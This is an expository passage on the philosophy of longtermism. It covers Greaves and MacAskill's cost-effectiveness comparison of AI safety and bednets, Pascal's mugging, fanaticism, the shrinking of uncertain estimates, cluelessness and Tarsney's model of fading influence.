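| Change | Lives per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4,000 times as good |
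| 10¹² future lives instead of 10¹⁴ | 1 | 40 times as good |
| A 0.001% chance of catastrophe instead of 0.1% | 1 | 40 times as good |
| $1 billion prevents 0.001% of catastrophes instead of 1% | 0.1 | 4 times as good |
| Both of the two previous changes | 0.001 | One twenty-fifth as good |
| Each year counts for 1% less than the year before | About 0.01 | Less than half as good |

No single change to the three numbers in this table would make bednets the better choice. If the other figures are right, AI safety is the better choice whenever more than 25 billion future lives are at stake, which is only 250 years at ten billion lives a century. Anyone who accepts what Greaves and MacAskill say about AI can therefore favor AI safety without assuming an astronomical number of future lives.

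A smaller risk and less effective spending together reverse the result. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable, though they accept that the question is contentious. They cite surveys of AI researchers to show that 0.1% is a low figure for the risk, but they offer only their own judgement for the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. If the money were as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, the expected gain would be zero however many people the future held. They think it too pessimistic to suppose that AI safety efforts are no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

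The figure for effectiveness also explains most of the estimated advantage of spending on AI over spending on pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the risk from AI is 22 times as large as the risk from a pandemic, but that $100 spent on AI does 5,500 times as much good. The remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that $1 billion reduces the risk from AI by the same proportion as $250 billion reduces the risk from pandemics. The $250 billion pays for a general improvement in health care, while the $1 billion pays for targeted work, so the comparison is hardly fair to pandemic research. A cheaper programme that concentrated on the worst outbreaks could close much of the gap.

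Even if nobody now knows how to spend $1 billion well, a society could pay for research into what works, or invest the money and wait for a better opportunity. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on condition that most of it stay invested for a century and the rest for two. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill therefore argue that a critic must be nearly certain that no good project will ever turn up, not just show that today's projects are useless. This is an answer to anyone who thinks the problem is hard for now, but it assumes that whoever controls the money later will recognise a good project and pay for it.

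### Do the sums depend on utilitarianism?

The last row of the table changes a moral assumption instead of an estimate. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless future with a constant population is worth only about 100 undiscounted years. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount like this defeats their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Economists are less united. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

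The expected-value case does not rest entirely on the total view. The asteroid and pandemic calculations are much weaker on a person-affecting view, but some disasters involving AI would leave a huge population alive. A dictator might use superintelligent machines to suppress every rebellion and then hand power to a system programmed to preserve his ideology forever. Preventing this would improve the lives of people who will exist in any case, or at least of a population of much the same size. Greaves and MacAskill note that it would be worth doing even if the future were likely to contain more misery than happiness. The narrowest person-affecting views still do not support this conclusion, because different people would live under the dictator than in a free society, and these views do not allow comparisons between the two groups.

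The AI case is therefore the hardest to reject on moral grounds, although it is also the hardest to support with data. A sceptic about population ethics can't use the better-documented asteroid figures instead, because those figures are about extinction.

Even if work on the far future does the most good, people may not be obliged to do it. A parent may buy her own child a bicycle without first checking whether a stranger needs the money more. To get from the axiological claim to the deontic one, Greaves and MacAskill argue as follows:

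1. When a great deal is at stake, the best options violate nobody's rights and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions today meet these conditions.
3. So in these decisions people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The first step is plausible because most people accept that in wartime they must give up luxuries and even take some risk with their lives. The second step is easiest to accept for a donor who has already decided how much to give, since choosing one charity over another costs her nothing extra and violates nobody's rights. It is less obvious for a government deciding how much to tax people today, although Greaves and MacAskill think that rich societies are far from the limit of what morality could demand.

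Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to a vast number of people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton in the Second World War could have had a duty to fight even though his enlisting barely changed any one person's prospects. They credit an anonymous referee with pointing out an important difference. A donor who turns from present needs to the far future may be abandoning identifiable people the donor could have saved, which the Briton was not doing.

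### The size of the risk and the size of the change

People often defend work on a threat by pointing out how likely or how terrible it is, but a donor needs to know how much her money will alter it. The figures that Greaves and MacAskill use separate the two:

| Threat | Chance of catastrophe in the next century | Reduction from spending $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 360 billion |
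| Pandemic | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 550 million |
| Superintelligent AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The same $1 billion would buy enough nets to save 250,000 people. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the money would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 400 million to do as much good. Pandemic preparedness falls just short of that threshold, while AI safety far exceeds it. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, the threshold falls to 1 in 4 quintillion.

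Ignorance can make a risk larger without making it easier to reduce. Bostrom observed that when a scientist calculates a tiny chance of disaster, most of the danger may come from the possibility that her calculation is wrong. If her answer is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has made a serious error and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if she has, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a good reason to take the threat more seriously, but it doesn't show that a donor's money would help. If nobody understands the threat, the money may well make no difference.

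Greaves and MacAskill imagine a philanthropist called Shivani, who gives $10,000. If her gift does its proportional share of what $1 billion would achieve, it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. (They write $10 billion here, but their result requires the $1 billion they use elsewhere.) They expect small gifts to do at least that well, because charities tend to fund their best projects first, so each further dollar does less good. A small gift could do worse if a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size.

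They apply the same reasoning to a graduate, Adam, who can train as either an AI safety researcher or a development economist. Suppose his work is worth $100,000 a year, 80,000 Hours' rough figure for the movement's labour, and he works for 40 years. His career is then worth as much as a gift of $4 million and reduces the risk by 1 in 25 million. An error of a factor of ten in the 80,000 Hours figure would change the result by the same factor.

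On the restricted estimate, Shivani would save an expected 10,000 lives by giving her $10,000 to AI safety, compared with 2.5 by buying bed nets. But the nets would probably save two or three children, while the AI safety donation would almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. Greaves and MacAskill accept that expected value may be a poor guide when the chance of making a difference is so small, and consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

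## Objections to acting on tiny probabilities, from 2007

Someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value can lose her wallet to any stranger who promises a large enough reward, even if the promise is almost certainly false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2007, several years before Bostrom calculated that a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth 100 million lives.

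### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number is far larger.

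The threat is almost certainly empty. But some formal versions of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, base a claim's probability on how much information is needed to describe it, and the number of threatened victims can be written in a few symbols. Under such a rule, the probability shrinks much more slowly than the number of victims grows. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI that simply followed the calculation would give in, and he had no satisfactory solution.

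Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and used smaller numbers. His victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal:

1. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him.
2. The mugger says he can create happy days by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do so at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).
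3. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days.
4. The offer has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, at a cost of one.

Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet. As the EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out, the mugging involves only finite numbers, unlike Pascal's original wager, so he can't dismiss the offer as a puzzle about infinity.

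The case for reducing existential risk can take the same form. Shivani, the donor Greaves and MacAskill imagined, chooses a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe over funding bednets. Like Pascal, she picks the option with the higher expected value and will almost certainly get nothing. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) makes the resemblance explicit. In it, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

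In Pascal's mugging, Pascal has only the mugger's word for the reward, and the mugger can raise his offer whenever Pascal hesitates. Baumann replied to Bostrom in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that Pascal's confidence can fall as the promised reward grows. If Pascal always put the chance of receiving *N* happy days at 1 in 10*N*, every offer would have an expected value of a tenth of a happy day, and he would keep his wallet. This answer works less well against an astronomer's estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable, which nobody chose to win an argument. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, complains that people now use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes.

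### What fanaticism means

Fanaticism is the willingness to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain modest good, however tiny the chance, provided the good is large enough. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives an exact version. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that:

*V* with probability ε (and otherwise nothing) is better than *v* for certain.

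Under expected value theory, a gamble with probability ε of achieving value *V* is better than a certain value *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v* ÷ ε. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁵ people is better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

The definition covers every probability above zero, so a donor who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough good, but would refuse a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance however large the good, is not a fanatic. The problem also arises outside effective altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice.

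### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to reject, even if it seems absurd. In its example, a dying man has a ticket from God that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. The man accepts, and the devil offers another swap, which would again multiply the years by ten and reduce the man's chance of getting them to 99.9% of what it was.

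| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the man's expected years of life by 9.99, and each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, he predictably dies that night.

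If he was right to take every trade, the correct theory is reckless. That is nearly the same as being fanatical, which means that a tiny chance of a big enough prize beats any sure thing. If he should have stopped somewhere, the correct theory is timid, meaning that at that point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a 0.1% cut in his chance of winning. Otherwise, each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. Then "better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

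Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of these three features. The devil could offer lives saved instead of years, and could make each cut in probability as small as he liked. Beckstead and Thomas leave intransitivity largely to other philosophers. One well-known difficulty with intransitive preferences is that someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, might pay a small fee for every trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then start over.

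### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson's first reaction is that the donor should save the person.

But he does not trust that reaction, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to be wary of intuition, although someone who wrongly treats 1% as zero could still be right to ignore a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

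His positive arguments do not assume expected value theory. In one, about scale, he imagines a donor who would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. He asks whether she would also turn down the gamble to save one person.

- If she would take the gamble over saving one person, she can multiply every number in that choice by 1,000. The odds and proportions stay the same, but now she prefers the sure thing. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that her ranking should change.
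- If she would always choose the sure thing, even to provide the slightest benefit, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities with a huge gulf between them. A trivial benefit at the higher probability would be at least as good as saving a galaxy at the lower one.

Another argument is based on uncertainty about the past. On the total view, the value of the world includes everything that has ever happened, including the lives of the ancient Egyptians, and nobody knows exactly how well those lives went. If a donor's uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one extra person for certain hardly changes the chance that the world's total value reaches any particular level. A small chance of an enormous gain can raise the chance of reaching every level by more. Almost everyone agrees that an option with this advantage is better, so a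 donor who rejects fanaticism must sometimes take the gamble merely because she is unsure about Egypt.

Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley and that years of excavation could remove it. The donor knows that, whatever she dug up, she would conclude that the gamble was no better than the sure thing. Yet until she digs, she must say that the gamble is better. Wilkinson finds this more irrational than fanaticism.

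The Egyptian argument works only if there is very wide uncertainty, and Wilkinson accepts that a person may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem. But he cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that our ignorance of how many planets are inhabited has the same effect in many cases, at least for gambles with odds of one in a billion or better. If Tarsney is right, even people who reject fanaticism should accept many of the long shots that existential risk researchers recommend.

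According to an EA Forum summary, Greaves and MacAskill cite Wilkinson's paper in answer to the charge of fanaticism. *Ethics* published that paper in January 2022, and the debate has continued there with *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024), which appeared in the January 2025 issue.

### The price of recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas are less willing than Wilkinson to accept the result. One of their worries involves the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1 in 2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1 in 4 chance of 4 units, a 1 in 8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who plays should therefore want to give up whatever she wins, even a million units, for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble creates a problem for every reckless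 theory, including those that do not use expected value.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a reckless person will become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any sure thing, the same chance of an endless life must be at least as good. They imagine that our descendants are almost certain that nobody can achieve anything of infinite value. These descendants could use their resources to build a utopia, but if they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to achieve it. They would keep looking even as each failure made them more certain that the search was hopeless.

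At present the obsession might change little in practice, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes is also the most likely to find an infinite good, if one exists. But it would change people's reasons. Avoiding lung cancer would be a minor reason not to smoke, and the main one would be the chance of living until somebody discovered how to make life infinitely valuable.

### Ignoring small enough probabilities

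Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that without this rule, people who maximise expected utility will in some situations very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. As Wilkinson explains it, each of us lives only once, but a policy of taking long shots gives good average results only over a great many attempts.

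Wilkinson replies that what matters morally is how the whole world goes, and many people make separate decisions that affect it. If they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. This is a good answer for medical researchers working on different diseases, but a weaker one for extinction, because 100,000 donors trying to prevent the same catastrophe share a single outcome, so their results can't average out.

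Monton's proposal also needs a rule for what counts as one possibility. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and the chance of extinction this century is 1 in 1,000. The chance of extinction on any particular day is then about 1 in 36 million. If we treat extinction on each day as a separate possibility, we will ignore every one of them, and so ignore a risk that we meant to take seriously.

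Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. But then a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives that fell just below the probability threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one such life that was just above it. Some long shots would also survive. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 could still outweigh any sure thing. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold and concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

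### Limiting how good an outcome can be

The other main response is to say that value has an upper limit. As the prize grows, each addition is worth less, and eventually nothing the devil can offer is worth even a slight extra risk. However many happy days the mugger promises, their value will never exceed the limit.

A limit leads to strange choices even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose that ten billion extra years of happy life would bring someone very close to it, and she must choose between two bets on a fair coin:

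| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

On this view, she should choose A because avoiding one second of misery is worth more to her than the extra years in B.

A limit on value also makes distant events matter. If wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe may already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would do almost no good. Beckstead and Thomas think this is plainly wrong. They add that a limit can itself lead people to act on tiny probabilities. People in a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past might have to act on an unlikely theory that the records are forged, because only then would the world be far enough from the limit for their help to matter much.

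A limit on value would weaken the case for strong longtermism when that case relies on the largest future populations. If value levelled off at around 10¹⁴ lives, a future with 10²⁴ lives would be hardly any better than one with 10¹⁴. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of suffering become less bad as they accumulate. Someone who limited only the value of good outcomes could refuse a mugger who promises happiness. But if she counted each death as much as the last, she would still give in to Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill. She would also have to put preventing a future of astronomical suffering ahead of almost everything else.

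Believing that value probably has a limit may not prevent reckless choices. Suppose a person is 99% sure that value has a limit and 1% sure that it has none, and she also uses expected value to deal with her moral uncertainty. One per cent of an unlimited value is still unlimited, so her choices will be reckless. She could avoid this by acting only on the moral theory she finds most likely, but then she would give no weight to the chance that she is mistaken.

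In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from Beckstead and Thomas. He argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when it gives bad results. That is enough to justify refusing the mugger, but it is less helpful to Shivani, who needs to know whether the theory gives a bad result for her own long shot.

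### Shrinking uncertain estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky questioned the estimates of donors who base their decisions on explicit expected-value formulas. He proposed combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

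Suppose that the good done by different projects follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of projects score between −1 and 1. If errors in the estimates also follow a bell curve, the adjusted figure is:

estimate × 1 ÷ (1 + *e*²)

where *e* is the standard deviation of the error.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
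| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the larger claim gets less weight because its error has grown in proportion. A mugger who raises his offer without adding evidence therefore makes it less attractive. When Karnofsky reposted *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* on the LessWrong blog, he offered the adjustment as a new solution to Pascal's mugging. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) similarly continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected utilities.

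The adjustment also helps with the "optimizer's curse". A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate out of fifty will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's essay as a proposed solution.

How far an estimate should shrink depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true score of 100 practically impossible. But effective altruism began with the discovery that some ways of saving lives are well over a hundred times as cost-effective as others. A prior that allowed for rare, exceptional projects would shrink the same estimates much less. *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates*, a reader's summary, reports Karnofsky's view that the right adjustment is usually too hard to formalise, so much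 of it is left to judgement.

Karnofsky's objection is compatible with expected value theory, since a donor can still choose the option with the highest adjusted estimate. But it changes which risks look most promising to work on. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety depends on their own judgement, so it should shrink far more than their estimates for asteroids, which rest partly on a completed survey.

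### Are the probabilities really tiny?

Many people who work on existential risk reply that the mugging is irrelevant to them because the risks are large. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If governments could together reduce that to one in ten, the risk would fall by almost seven percentage points, and justifying the effort would not require an unusual theory of rationality.

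This reply is weaker in Shivani's case because her $10,000 reduces the risk by only 1 in 10 billion. She could accept Ord's estimate and still expect her gift to make no difference.

Voters are in a similar position. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would do £100 more good for each of 60 million people. The vote has an expected value of £600, although it will almost certainly change nothing. Few people would compare this voter to Pascal in the alley. If every voter ignored such small chances, nobody would vote. If 100,000 donors like Shivani ignored theirs, AI safety would lose $1 billion. It would be odd to say that the group should act but none of its members has a reason to.

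The comparison only partly answers the objection. The voter's chance of making a difference is 1,000 times Shivani's. Elections happen often enough for researchers to study how close they are, and a vote for a candidate can only add to that candidate's total. Nobody has comparable evidence about donations to AI safety, some of which might increase the danger. Karnofsky's adjustment would therefore leave the voter's estimate almost unchanged and could shrink Shivani's drastically.

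Shivani can give to AI safety without being a fanatic, as long as she would refuse to act on some even smaller chance. But not everyone who appeals to the size of the future can reply that the risks are large. If a donor relies on 10²⁴ future lives to justify a $1 billion project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a quintillion, she is betting on a tiny probability even when she counts everyone's contributions together.

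## Whether effects on the far future can be predicted, from 2000

A donor willing to bet on tiny probabilities still needs a reason to think her gift shifts them in the right direction. A scholarship might train a scientist who stops a pandemic or one who starts it. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for being unable to say whether an act's unforeseen long-run effects make it better or worse than its alternative. The problem is older than effective altruism, and it threatens the case for bednets as well as the case for AI safety.

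### Small acts with large consequences

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness to attack consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, in which an act's rightness depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* break his argument into steps. Many acts affect which people come to exist, and those people affect everyone after them, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny share of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, hardly anyone can tell whether an important act was right. Even Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust would be nearly impossible to judge. But we know that Hitler acted wrongly, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

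One reply is that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are at stake, so the reasons we know about keep their full strength. An EA Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that distant consequences could matter even if nobody can track them.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) accepted much of Lenman's picture. A woman who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which sperm fertilises an egg. A different child is then born, who does different things over a lifetime and has different descendants. The effects persist rather than fading like ripples on a pond, as some earlier philosophers had hoped they would.

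The later effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800. The woman's kindness is therefore about as likely to have made the world worse as better.

Greaves thought this did not undermine decisions based on expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If the woman deciding whether to help gives both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, which then depends only on the old lady's safe crossing. Greaves called such cases simple.

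This answer needs some version of the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, which can give contradictory probabilities. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the chance that it is red seems to be 1 in 2 when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower when they are "red", "blue", "yellow" and so on. Greaves replied that this refutes only an unrestricted principle, and that medical researchers rely on a restricted one whenever they begin a statistical analysis without favouring any result. Mason had argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

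Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubted that there is always an unknown fact about what would have happened if we had acted differently. If you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub, there may be no fact about how a coin tossed after your visit to the pub would have landed, let alone about which children people would have conceived. This is a problem for theories that compare what would have happened, though theories that compare probabilities can avoid it more easily.

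### Reasons on both sides

Greaves found a harder problem in what she called complex cases, where someone has reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects than another, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example was bednets. Charity evaluators count the lives that nets save, but a saved child also adds to the population and may later have children. Parents may also have fewer babies when they expect more of them to survive, which would slow population growth. Even if someone could work out the overall effect on population, people disagree about whether the world is overpopulated or underpopulated. Foreign-funded clinics and nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. Any of these effects could exceed the benefit to the child.

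Indifference does not help, because the arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetrical, and inconclusive evidence is not necessarily evenly balanced. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believed.

Greaves herself was unsure how serious the complex problem is. People choose careers, have children and vote on taxes when the reasons on both sides are just as hard to weigh, and most of them don't feel paralysed. A donor may feel worse about it only because she is making a sacrifice solely to do good.

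One way to represent the problem is to give up the assumption that a rational person always has a single probability for each possibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donation to bednets does 1 unit of direct good and will also either add or subtract 10 units through its effects on population. If *q* is the chance that the population effects are good, the expected value is:

1 + 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 9

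The donation is worth making if *q* is above 0.45. If the evidence supports every value from 0.4 to 0.6 equally well, the expected value runs from −1 to 3, and arithmetic can't tell the donor what to do. Greaves compared three rules for such cases:

| Rule | What it implies for this donor |
|---|---|
| An act is permissible unless another act does better on every reasonable probability | She may give or not give |
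| An act is permissible only if no other act does better on any reasonable probability | Both giving and not giving are wrong |
| An act is definitely permissible only if it does best on every reasonable probability, and definitely wrong only if it does best on none | There is no definite answer |

She thought the last rule best explained why people feel uneasy in these cases, but she allowed that a rational person might have to settle on one probability and act on it.

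In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, applied the most permissive of these rules to the movement's own advice. Effective altruists would tell a donor to choose the Against Malaria Foundation over a charity that grants the wishes of sick children in rich countries. Mogensen argued that if long-run effects dominate, and the donor's evidence about them supports a wide range of probabilities, then neither gift is better on all of those probabilities, so under this rule she may choose either. A longtermist who wants to criticise her choice must claim to know more about the distant future than seems reasonable, or find a stricter rule.

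Mogensen's result depends on how wide the range is. In the example above, a donor who could narrow *q* to between 0.5 and 0.6 would know that she should give.

### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Other philosophers have kept precise probabilities and asked how quickly our influence fades. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compared two ways of spending $1 million. The first is a public health programme that produces 10,000 years of healthy life, a figure based on a GiveWell estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. The second is research that slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumed that the research does no other good, and counted its benefits only from the year 3022.

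Whether humanity survives to 3022 makes a difference only until what Tarsney called an exogenous nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere to take its place.

If people begin to settle other stars in that year, the expected value of the research is:

*p* × ∫₀ᵀ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*st*)] × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

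The bracket gives the value of civilisation in year *t*, on Earth and around the *n* stars that people have reached by then. The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no nullifying event has yet happened. The integral adds up the expected value over the years until time *T*, and *p* is the increase in the chance of survival. Because settlers spread in all directions, the number of stars reached grows roughly with the cube of time.

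Tarsney mostly chose values that would make things hard for longtermism:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Increase in the chance of surviving to 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| *v*ₑ | Value on Earth | 6 billion years of healthy life per year |
| *v*ₛ | Value around each settled star | 300 million years of healthy life per year |
| *s* | Speed of settlement | One-tenth of the speed of light |
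| *T* | When the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| *r* | Nullifying events per year | Unknown |

He estimated *p* by supposing that everyone on Earth, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

In Tarsney's other model, humanity stays on Earth in a steady state. The formula leaves out the stars, and the model ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may make the planet uninhabitable. The next table gives the value of the research in both models as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

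| Chance of a nullifying event each year | With expansion into space | On Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If civilisation expands beyond Earth, the research is the better choice as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. If civilisation stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once in 83 million years, a condition Tarsney considered extremely demanding. Over part of the range, making the events ten times rarer makes the research 10,000 times as valuable, because civilisation lasts longer and has more time to grow.

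Much of the pessimism in the last column comes from the low value of *p*. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion of AI safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. In proportion, $1 million would reduce it by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. With that value of *p*, AI safety would be six times as good as the health programme even if humanity never left Earth and faced a nullifying event every thousand years on average.

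### How much depends on remote possibilities

Nobody knows the right value of *r*, and Tarsney argued that picking one would be a mistake. Suppose a sceptic sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that its civilisation will be so stable that nullifying events come at most once in a million years. The combined probability is one in a million. Multiplying that by 47 million gives 47, so this possibility alone makes the research 47 times as good as the health programme.

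If the sceptic ignores it, and expects humanity to stay on Earth with a nullifying event every thousand years, the research is worth about one eighty-thousandth as much as the health programme. So nearly all of the case for the research depends on a future that she thinks almost certainly won't happen, and her money has a 2 in 100 trillion chance of affecting survival at all.

Tarsney also considered civilisations that run vast numbers of digital minds around each star. He thought it overconfident to put their probability below one in a million, assuming that people settle the stars. An anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested that 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ might be low enough. No evidence can settle a disagreement of that size, yet someone who strictly maximises expected value would have to base her decision on it.

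Tarsney concluded that longtermism passes his test if people are willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but that on some plausible views it then depends on fanaticism, the willingness to act on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. On more optimistic assumptions, in which $1 million reduces the risk by 1 in 10 million and a large, stable future is fairly likely, a donor's chance of success would still be small, but many orders of magnitude greater.

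### Do the effects wash out?

Eric Schwitzgebel attacked longtermism on his blog in 2022 and later in an essay, *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He claimed that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we do now will have more than a negligible good influence on the world in a billion years. One reason he gave is that small uncertainties compound, so an effect that must survive one unpredictable period after another has only a tiny chance of remaining both present and good. Another is cluelessness about distant effects. He doubted that we can know whether even a nuclear war would be bad for the world a billion years later, since the survivors might learn to be more careful.

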